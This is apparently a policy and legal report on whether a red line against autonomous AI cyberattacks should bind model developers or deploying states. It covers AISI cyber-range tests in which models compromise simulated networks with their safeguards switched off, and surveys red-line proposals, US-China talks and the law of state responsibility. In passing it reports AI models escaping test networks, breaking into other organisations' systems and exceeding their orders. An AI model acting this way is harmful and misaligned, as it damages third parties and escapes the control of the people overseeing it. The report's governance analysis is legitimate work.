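# Who should be bound by a red line on autonomous AI cyberattacks: model developers or deploying states

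## The question and the parties it concerns

A red line is an agreed limit that is meant to hold in all circumstances, whatever the benefits of crossing it. Several proposals would draw one around AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own, but they often leave open whether it would bind the companies that train capable models, the states that attack with them, or both. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeals to governments but also calls for "all advanced AI providers" to be accountable to shared thresholds. The question has some urgency because heads of government have begun to talk of a worldwide agreement. At the end of November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when his country takes over the G20 presidency, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

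In a simple case, a company in state A trains a model. State B's cyber command, a military unit for operations in computer networks, builds an agent on that model and deploys it against an adversary. The agent runs on rented computers in state C. As a result, a hospital in state D loses its patient records for a week.

The company in state A is the developer because it trained the model and decided how to release it. The deployer is whoever sets a model to work on a task, here the cyber command. The command is an organ of state B, so B is the deploying state. That term also covers a state acting through others. A host state has jurisdiction over the developer or over the computers from which the agent acts, so A and C are both host states. State D is the injured state.

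These roles change if the story changes slightly. If a ransomware gang replaces the cyber command, there is still a deployer but no deploying state. If the company runs its own model in a security test and the model escapes, the company is both developer and deployer. A government may also hire a private firm to carry out the operation. In Just Security in August 2026, an analyst at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found nothing that excluded AI agents in a United States government memo on cyber operations by private companies. The analyst thought the administration was probably open to firms running such agents on its behalf. Such a firm would be the deployer, and the United States would be the deploying state.

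Who crossed the line in the opening case depends on what the line forbids. If it forbids states to attack with such agents, B crossed it. If it forbids companies to release models above a certain level of ability without safeguards, any breach took place in A, perhaps a year before the hospital lost its records, and B's decision to attack is not part of that breach. C may have known nothing about any of this.

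### What an autonomous cyber agent is

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an occasional paper from the Australian Army's research centre, defines an autonomous cyber capability as software that can operate in its surroundings and work towards a goal that people set beforehand, "without direct or real-time human control". On this account, people control the software in advance by choosing its goal and switching it on, even if nobody chooses the individual steps. The paper therefore treats the software as a tool with no separate standing in law. If so, the agent itself cannot owe the duty, and a person, a company or a state must.

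The definition is very broad, though. Many firewalls meet it, so a limit on everything autonomous in this sense would cover a good deal of ordinary security software. Stuxnet also meets it. This malware, discovered in 2010 and reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Natanz had no outside network connection, so the makers had to write everything the program would need into its code beforehand. It spread, found its target and did its damage without further orders, but it was following fixed instructions.

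Governments now worry about AI systems that plan cyber operations as well as carry them out. In this report, an autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of a cyber operation without a human approving each one. These agents vary in how autonomous they are, and a human operator may still choose the target and check on the operation twice a day.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) use the term MAICAs for "fully autonomous AI agents that plan and execute cyber operations". They expect states to build them because threatening power, fuel and water supplies is a strong means of coercion, and because an agent that retaliates by itself after an enemy has cut off the leadership could deter attack cheaply, which would appeal to smaller powers without nuclear weapons. Their argument is based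 on these incentives. They acknowledged in June 2025 that there was no public evidence that anyone had fielded a fully autonomous agent, and they regarded autonomous decision-making late in an operation as the weakest part of the technology.

### What such agents can do

That judgement quickly became outdated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their attacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a set goal for the intruder. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version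 of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. This is a problem for any rule that depends on measured ability, because the model's name had not changed and a single test at its announcement would have missed the gain.

The Last Ones range had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the goal. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with much stronger security controls and no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gave the count as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models' objective was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and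 they had no instructions on how to do so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

These results may overstate or understate what the models could do in a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No human security team was watching, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a router fault let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The network was also small and had no real users. However, AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could each improve them.

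Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could autonomously compromise some share of British company networks, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He also concluded that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or slip past a capable security team. Help Net Security also reported his conclusions. If he is right, state B's agent is technically plausible today, at least against a hospital with ordinary defences.

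A second measurement bears more directly on who can be held to a rule, because it concerns an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls, or lets chosen partners do so, and can refuse a customer or cut one off. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's involvement. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release. In their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

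The same month, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by 4–7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber ability during 2027. If he is right, states and gangs will by then be able to run agents that capable, and no company will be able to refuse them access.

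### How international law reaches a company

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard statement of the rules, states must perform in good faith the treaties they join, and a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A company does not sign the treaty or become a party to it, and a foreign state ordinarily cannot bring a claim against the company under it.

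A treaty therefore binds the developer in state A only after several steps. The treaty has to require each party to regulate companies under its jurisdiction, a duty known as national implementation. State A's legislature then has to pass the required law, and a regulator or court there has to apply it. If A ratifies the treaty but does nothing more, the developer may have broken no law by releasing its model. A has breached the treaty, and the other parties can complain to A. If A never joined, no one in A has breached the treaty, whatever the model does.

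There are exceptions. International courts can try individuals for war crimes, and European Union regulations apply to companies directly, without a national statute in between. The Union's power to do this also comes from treaties among its member states. A worldwide red line would have no such institution unless states created one. "Binding developers" therefore nearly always means binding states to regulate developers, and all the designs below formally bind states. They differ in whether states promise to restrain their own forces, their companies, or both.

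States have said little to each other about autonomous agents in particular. United Nations expert groups agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace, as *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* recounts, but they largely ignored autonomy. Separate talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have dealt with autonomous weapons since 2014, but have focused mostly on physical systems. US policy on autonomy in weapons expressly excludes systems for cyberspace operations. Neither set of talks has focused on autonomous cyberattacks, so the drafters of a red line on them could not simply adopt an answer from either.

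### Three designs

Under a developer-only rule, states would agree on a capability bar, a level of measured cyber ability above which a model's developer has duties. OpenAI's safety rules already include such a bar, under which a model counts as "Critical" if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Each state would require the companies under its jurisdiction to test models against the bar and to withhold, secure or restrict those above it. The rule would not limit how states themselves use such models.

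Under a rule that binds only states, each participating state would promise that neither its own forces nor contractors and others acting for it would attack with autonomous cyber agents. The promise could cover all such attacks or only those on listed targets, such as hospitals and power grids. Each country would still decide what companies may build and sell.

Under the combined rule, a single instrument would commit each state to observe the limit itself and to impose duties on the developers under its jurisdiction. If all four states in the opening case were parties, B would be accountable for the attack and A for whether it had regulated the company.

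### Legal evidence and policy evidence

Legal sources can answer much of the question of who is bound today, but they are only one input to the policy question of who ought to be bound. The wording of the existing proposals shows what their supporters want and how much they have left undecided, but not whether any state would accept them. The law of state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in articles in 2001, includes rules on attribution, which determine when an act counts as the act of a state. These rules make it possible to work out what B already owes D, and so how much a new promise by states would add. The duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps against serious harm to others from activities under its jurisdiction, allows a similar calculation for A and C.

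Laws already in force for developers are evidence that legislatures can write such duties and that companies can operate under them. But these laws are recent, and there has been little enforcement so far to judge them by.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 help show who was in a position to stop an agent once it was running, a practical question that legal texts cannot settle. The public record is skewed, however, because much of it comes from companies that found misuse or accidents on their own systems and chose to publish. A covert operation that a state runs on its own computers is very unlikely to appear in it. Few recorded cases of state use would therefore be weak evidence that states are not conducting such operations.

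Earlier treaties on dangerous technologies are the closest thing to a test of the designs, because their negotiators had to divide duties between governments and private industry, and some of the treaties have been in operation for decades. How far their lessons apply to AI is debatable. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant and measure its stocks, but an open-weight model can be copied onto a few disks without removing the original.

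## What the proposed red lines say about who must comply

In March 2024, a group of leading AI scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. The fourth, as worded in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that "No AI system should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

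### A limit on what a system can do

The grammatical subject of that sentence is an AI system, so the reader has to look elsewhere in the statement for whoever must comply. The words "able to" matter as well. The scientists' line on power-seeking forbids a system to "take actions" of a certain kind, so a system would cross it by acting. Their cyber line depends on ability. Read literally, the model in the opening case crossed it as soon as it could carry out such an attack, even if state B had never used it. (Whether states should ban an ability or only conduct is a separate choice, which the next section takes up.)

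The scientists gave no figure for "serious" losses and no scale for "equivalent harm", so it is unclear whether a hospital losing its records for a week would qualify. They also did not say how to treat a model that can carry out an attack but normally refuses. AISI switched the safeguards off for its Zero Energy test, and a developer could reasonably object that customers never receive the model in that state. The objection is much weaker for an open-weight model, since whoever downloads it can try to remove its safeguards.

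The statement is clearer about who must prove compliance. The scientists wrote that the "onus should be on developers" to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, and suggested rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as ways to do it. Governments would enforce the lines. Each would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and national regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found its regulations up to standard.

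AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, correctly classifies the IDAIS statement as applying mainly to governments, even though developers carry the burden of proof. IDAIS proposed that states implement the red lines nationally, with trade as their incentive.

State B's cyber command fits badly into this scheme. If the command trained its own model, it would be a developer, and nothing in the statement exempts it. But the threat of losing market access works best on organisations that sell products, which a military laboratory does not do. The regulator that would have to register the laboratory's model also belongs to the same government.

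### An appeal to governments about AI providers

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, backed by more than 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. It urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It called for red lines that would hold AI providers accountable and build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

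The appeal contains no specific prohibitions, on cyberattacks or anything else. Its signatories did not specify who would have to prove compliance, or whether the agreement would restrict governments' own use of AI. Such a broad coalition may have found it easier to agree on a deadline than on specific prohibitions.

A related article on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, explains more fully who would have to comply by separating limits on use from limits on behaviour. A limit on use restricts deployers and users. For example, nobody may deploy a system for mass surveillance, even if it is technically capable of it. A limit on behaviour restricts the system's design, so the developer must ensure that the system does not do the forbidden thing "even if explicitly instructed to do so", and must show this before deployment.

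The article's worked examples include surveillance, biological weapons and impersonation, but not cyberattacks. Its distinction between limits on use and limits on behaviour still applies easily to cyberattacks. A limit on use would forbid state B's cyber command from sending an agent against the hospital, while a limit on behaviour would require the company in state A to build a model that refuses such an order.

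The second version may have a gap. In the biological example, the model must refuse every request for help with weapons, but the article then explains this as never giving detailed help to "an unauthorised user". A cyber rule would probably need a similar qualification, because companies hire security testers, who increasingly use AI, to break into their networks. Once a rule allows for authorised users, a government can authorise its own cyber command, so a limit on behaviour would stop criminals but leave B free to attack.

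In the article's account, policymakers, regulators and experts first define what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable and narrow the grey area in between. Developers then bear the burden of proving that their systems stay on the acceptable side. According to the article, "probably they cannot" do so for many current systems based on large language models. The inner workings of these models are opaque, and models that learn by imitating people can pick up unsafe behaviour. A statistical test is not enough, because attackers deliberately search for the rare input that defeats the safeguards.

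The article responds that regulators should set the standard anyway, as they do for nuclear plants, whose operators must show that failure is extremely unlikely before starting a plant. This position is coherent, but applied strictly to cyberattacks, it might keep every leading model off the market, and a government that agreed to it would have to accept that result.

### What the Athens participants thought they could enforce

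In December 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that helped launch the Global Call, held a session of its Athens Roundtable in London. There, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks should never be permitted and how to enforce those limits. They came from government, industry, civil society and universities, and included staff of AI companies and national AI safety institutes. The Future Society published its account of the session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, in February 2026. The lists in it record ideas with notable support and do not represent full consensus.

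The participants counted systems built to plan and carry out cyberattacks autonomously among the unacceptable risks, but neither of the two red lines listed under cyber capabilities forbids such attacks. One would ban deploying models that can communicate in hidden codes. The other would limit what sensitive data and infrastructure outside companies' models can access until those models pass security audits. Both concern which models companies release and where customers install them.

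The participants were more definite about enforcement. Many warned that red lines would become "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification. There was strong consensus that evaluators fully independent of industry should test models before deployment. Under one proposal, governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license private certifiers to check models against them, much as product-safety laboratories certify electrical goods. A developer that failed could lose its licence to operate. Another suggestion was that regulators start by measuring whether companies keep to the limits in their own safety policies.

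None of these mechanisms would apply to a cyber command, and the participants seem to have known this. They expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough to escape a red line. In discussing military AI, they also raised the problem that a human may approve each step without really considering it, which an outside inspector can hardly distinguish from a real decision. Participants broadly preferred gradual work through procurement rules, model laws and existing regulators to waiting for an ambitious treaty. This practical approach favours duties on companies, because those are the duties procurement officers and regulators can impose.

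### Limits on what states may do

Other proposals apply to states. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. In September 2026 two participants published proposals on autonomous cyber operations, which The Straits Times described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

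Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. She reasoned that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed explicit red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He also proposed protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.

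Sisson's rule concerns only who initiates an attack, so a human officer could launch an agent against a power grid and let it plan every later step without breaking the rule. In the opening case, B's cyber command decided to deploy the agent, so B would have complied even if the hospital counted as strategically important. Jiang's protection for healthcare might have covered the hospital, depending on how strong he meant it to be. Because both proposals concern the United States and China, neither would protect a hospital in a third country.

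Jiang addressed part of the difficulty by calling for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. In an earlier collection from the same dialogue, Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, had described how a crisis could begin with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use AI provocatively. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, replied with a list of possible pledges, including a mutual promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That promise is stricter than a rule about initiation, because a human order would not excuse the attack.

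Kahl also explained why such promises are hard to check. Cyber tools with military uses are likely to sit on civilian as well as military networks, and an outside observer can rarely tell which military platforms contain AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who also replied to Sisson, wanted states to be able to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval. Neither the September proposals as reported nor these replies assigned the checking to an outside body, so the two governments would mostly have to judge each other's compliance.

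Dubber and Lazar, who expect states to build military AI cyber agents, also addressed governments but did not recommend a ban. They argued that offensive cyber tools are cheap and deniable, and that compliance is difficult to verify because a state cannot reveal the software flaws it exploits without making them useless. They argued that code also spreads in a way that nuclear material does not. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals and other attackers quickly used them. Dubber and Lazar believed a ban would not deter rogue states or criminals and might make defenders complacent.

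The proposed remedies assign different duties to governments, researchers and infrastructure operators. Governments should not pass models capable of autonomous cyberattacks to proxy groups, even when deniability is tempting, and should avoid operations that could leak the tools. Researchers should weigh the risks before publishing model parameters or training code. Operators of power and water systems should divide their networks into separate segments and keep manual controls that work without the networks. The advice on proxies comes closest to a red line on state conduct, but it covers only who obtains an agent, so a state could still use one itself.

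The table sorts the texts by addressee.

| Addressee | Text | What it would restrict | Who must prove compliance | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, through their governments | IDAIS | AI systems able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously | Developers | National regulators, with international audits and market access |
| AI providers, through their governments | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Left for governments to agree | Not specified | Mechanisms for governments to agree |
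| Developers for behaviour; deployers and users for use | *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* | Forbidden behaviours and forbidden uses; no cyber example | Developers, for behaviour | Regulators |
| Mainly developers | The Future Society | Under cyber: models capable of hidden communication, and unaudited models' access to sensitive systems | Developers, with independent testers | Governments and licensed certifiers, under one proposal |
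| The United States and China | Sisson's proposal, in The Straits Times | AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command or strategic infrastructure that no human initiated | Not reported | Not reported |
| The United States and China | Jiang's proposal, in The Straits Times | Autonomous attacks on nuclear command, with protections for critical infrastructure | Not reported | Not reported |
| Governments, researchers and infrastructure operators | Dubber and Lazar | No ban; restraint in sharing tools | No one | No one |

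### Different communities and different fears

Whom a proposed red line binds tends to depend on what its writers fear. The Beijing scientists warned of catastrophe from misuse and loss of control, and the article on the OECD website warns of irreversible loss of human control. People with those fears will look first to the developer, who can test a model before anyone else has it and decide not to release it.

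Specialists in arms control and US-China relations worry more about escalation. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), written from the Tsinghua side of the dialogue, Xiao Qian warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. Sun suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, made a similar case before the presidents' May summit in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), recommending measures against accidents that would not put "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. A developer's proof of safety offers limited help against escalation, because an agent that obeys its orders perfectly can still start a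 crisis.

The division is not clean, because the communities disagree less about what might go wrong than about whose behaviour to change first. Dubber and Lazar write about military agents, but they fear losing control of an agent that copies itself across the world's networks until nobody can be sure of having removed it. Sisson's worry about a system that exceeds its instructions is a smaller version of the same fear. Kahl wanted the two governments to cooperate against non-state groups that misuse advanced models, and the Athens participants discussed a ban on AI that can launch nuclear weapons.

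### What Washington and Beijing have taken up

Before their autumn talks, the United States and China seemed more interested in restraining companies than their own cyber commands. Curbing AI-directed cyberattacks was the top American priority, according to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Under the reported proposal, AI laboratories in both countries would "police themselves" and share information to stop attacks from spreading. These accounts relied on anonymous sources. TNW also noted that, days earlier, Washington had asked the G20 not to write AI rules, and China had signed the resulting principles.

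China's state broadcaster also focused on developers, arguing in a post that the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies. It asked whether the United States should subject those companies to outside audits before asking China to restrict its own models. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quoted the post and judged self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents, in which American companies' models broke into other organisations' systems.

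China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US delegations had held talks by 21 September. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Neither announcement limits what a state or a company may do. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

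The channel resembles the hotline Jiang had proposed, although his was for military incidents. Its scope is uncertain. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. Calls may also go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has pointed out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing military line during the 2023 dispute over a suspected spy balloon.

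The talks moved closer to a limit on states when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, afterwards described an understanding between them. He told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve it, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That wording could apply equally to companies and armies.

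The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A week later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would also apply to states' own conduct. But none of these accounts mentions cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or infrastructure, and nobody has explained whether a week without hospital records would count as a major military action. The governments have therefore taken up the experts' general ideas, human control and a hotline, without their specific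 limits. There is little reason to credit the experts for this, since others had also asked for a hotline. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, though Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

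An agreement's wording is reasonable evidence of what its drafters intend, but it can establish little else. In their 2024 nuclear understanding, Biden and Xi plainly meant for humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called this an important point of agreement, but she also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The understanding does not forbid this, and it gives outsiders no way to check whether a human would make the decision.

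## When a state answers for an AI agent's cyber operation

State B may already owe state D something for the hospital, even though no government has signed a red line on autonomous cyberattacks. The relevant rules are in the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility. International courts apply the main parts of the Articles as customary law, which binds every state, even though the Articles are not a treaty. Their use in cyberspace is no longer very controversial. Macak (2016) observed that consistent state practice had already largely replaced the early doubts.

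### The two conditions

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution here is a legal question, separate from the factual question of whose agent it was. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) covers the rules in one chapter and evidence in another. D would have to succeed on both the law and the evidence.

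D would not have to prove that anyone in B meant to harm the hospital. Boutin explains in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022) that state responsibility is objective. Intention matters only if the particular obligation includes it, as the ban on genocide does. A state can also breach an obligation before any damage occurs. It must then end the breach, offer suitable assurances that it will not repeat it, and make reparation.

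The second condition is harder for D than the first. If B and D are at war, humanitarian law protects hospitals. In peacetime the position is less clear. In 2018 the British attorney general doubted that international law has a specific rule against cyber violations of another state's sovereignty that fall short of prohibited intervention. France took the opposite view a year later. Prohibited intervention requires coercion, meaning pressure on matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. Britain has since suggested that a covert operation that coercively cuts off essential medical services would count as intervention, but an agent that deleted the records while looking for something else may not have coerced anyone.

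D could therefore establish attribution and still lose the case. A red line on state conduct would help most here, because it would give D a definite obligation to invoke. Under a rule such as "No state shall attack a hospital with an autonomous cyber agent", D would not have to argue about sovereignty and coercion.

### The state's own forces

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ, including an army or a cyber command, an act of the state. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, October 2026) applies this rule to autonomous agents and finds the answer easy. If the command fields the system, the result is attributable to the state, whoever or whatever chose the individual target. A companion paper, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), adds that lawyers too often rely on Article 8, which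 covers private groups under a state's direction or control and is much harder to satisfy. Using it against a state's own military would make the injured state's case needlessly difficult.

Boutin thinks attribution is less simple, because she reads the Articles as attaching only human conduct to a state. On that reading, if an agent acts so independently that nothing its operator did or failed to do led to the harm, the operator's conduct cannot be the basis for attribution. She is particularly sceptical of nominal supervision by operators who cannot keep up with the system. A person who has two seconds to approve a recommendation based on data no human could read in a week has little real influence on the result.

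Boutin concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" as far as states are concerned. She looks further up the chain of command, to the people who bought the system, decided to deploy it and set its limits. Her example is an air defence system in automatic mode, which identifies incoming threats and fires at them by itself. The operator may have an abort button but little time and little idea of what is happening, so the conduct that counts is the decision to switch the system on. Those who make such decisions are also members of state organs, so Article 4 still applies.

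The two approaches give the same result in the opening case, because someone in B's cyber command decided to launch the agent. They could differ if nobody did, for example if the command was testing an agent that escaped from the test network, as company models did in the summer of 2026, and reached the hospital. On the simpler view, D needs to show that the system was the command's. On Boutin's view, D needs to show that a human act or omission contributed to the harm, such as a failure to isolate the test network. D could probably find one, but the evidence would be inside B's laboratory.

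The simpler view seems better for a tool. When a navy's missile veers off course and sinks a fishing boat, people still regard the sinking as the navy's act, even though no sailor steered the missile. Boutin's analysis is still useful because it identifies the decisions for which a state should keep records.

Neither approach settles whether an individual commander is guilty of a crime. Malik and colleagues point to the *Blaškić* appeal of 2004, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required proof that a commander had information putting him on notice of offences. Knowing of some risk was not enough. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is broader because it also covers military commanders who "should have known". But autonomy matters here because an agent working at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm is done. A state can therefore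 be responsible for an attack even if no court could convict anyone for it.

### When the agent exceeds its orders

Suppose the cyber command had told its agent to stay inside one ministry's network, and the agent used a shared password to get into the hospital's systems. B would say it had forbidden this.

Article 7 deals with disobedience by people. When a state organ, or a body exercising governmental authority, acts in that capacity, its conduct remains the state's even if it exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions. In the *Caire* case (1929), Mexican officers demanded money from a French citizen and shot him after he failed to pay. Mexico had not authorised this, but the claims commission held the state responsible because the men had acted as officers and used the means their position gave them.

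Article 7 refers to an organ, person or entity, so it does not cover an AI agent if the agent is merely software. Boutin considers treating a highly autonomous future system as an agent of the state in its own right, in which case Article 7 could apply along with Article 8. She is wary of this approach because it suggests that software has legal personality.

This point doesn't help B, however. If the agent is a tool, Article 7 is unnecessary, because the cyber command is the organ that acted and Article 4 covers what it did with its tools. It would also be strange if B had to answer for an officer who deliberately disobeyed but not for a program that B built and launched itself. An officer can go off duty and commit a crime as a private person, which would take the act outside Article 7, but an agent running on the command's credentials has no private capacity in which to act. The nearest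 equivalent is theft. If a gang steals a copy of the agent and runs it for ransom, the gang is the deployer and its attack is not B's conduct.

B might next claim that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. The closest excuse in the Articles is force majeure, in Article 23. It requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply, such as bad weather that forces a military aircraft into foreign airspace. A state can't use this excuse if its own conduct brought the situation about or if it had assumed the risk. A command that uses an agent because it will find routes nobody has thought of has surely assumed the risk that one of those routes will cause harm.

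Error is not on the list of excuses, so it can matter only if the obligation the state is said to have broken allows for it. Humanitarian law, for instance, generally judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can excuse force in other settings. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States described the shooting as a tragic mistake in self-defence and later paid compensation without accepting legal liability, but it did not deny that the ship's conduct was its own.

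What remains of the "unforeseeable machine" defence is therefore mostly about breach. B can argue that it coerced nobody, or that it took reasonable care where the obligation requires only care. It can also dispute how much it must pay, since Article 31 requires reparation only for injury that the wrongful act caused. If criminals recover the agent's code from the hospital's servers and use it against a second hospital, B will argue that the second hospital's loss is too remote.

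If the drafters of a red line write that states must not "intentionally" attack hospitals with autonomous agents, the defence that a state did not intend the attack will be fully available again. An obligation to ensure that a state's own agents do not attack hospitals, whatever their instructions, would greatly weaken that defence.

### Contractors, proxies and suppliers

States often prefer to have others carry out their cyber operations. According to Maddocks, writing in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, a state that hires a private entity answers for its conduct under the same two conditions as before: the conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's obligations. Attribution is harder to establish when a private entity acts.

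Article 5 covers private bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. The Commission's commentary on the Articles gives the example of a security firm that runs a prison. A firm with legal authority to seize criminals' servers would be similar. Article 7 also applies to such bodies, so the state remains responsible if they exceed their authority.

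Article 8 covers people who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough. If B pays a hacker to attack a particular hospital and he does, the attack is attributable to B. The difficult cases involve groups that have their own aims but receive help from a state.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set the standard for those cases in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. In the early 1980s the United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court ruled that this was not enough to make the contras' crimes American conduct, even if the United States had also selected targets and planned the whole campaign. Nicaragua would have needed to show that the United States had effective control of the specific operations in which the contras committed the crimes.

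The Court did attribute the mining of Nicaragua's ports to the United States, because the United States paid the men who laid the mines and American personnel directly instructed them. It also found that arming and training the contras was itself unlawful intervention. A state that gives an autonomous agent to a rebel group could therefore break the law by doing so, even if the group's use of the agent is never attributed to that state.

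In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber preferred a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. For an organised military group, it required only that the state have overall control. This meant the state had to help plan or coordinate the group's military activity as well as pay for it, but did not have to direct each operation. The tribunal used the test to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia, and therefore whether the war was international.

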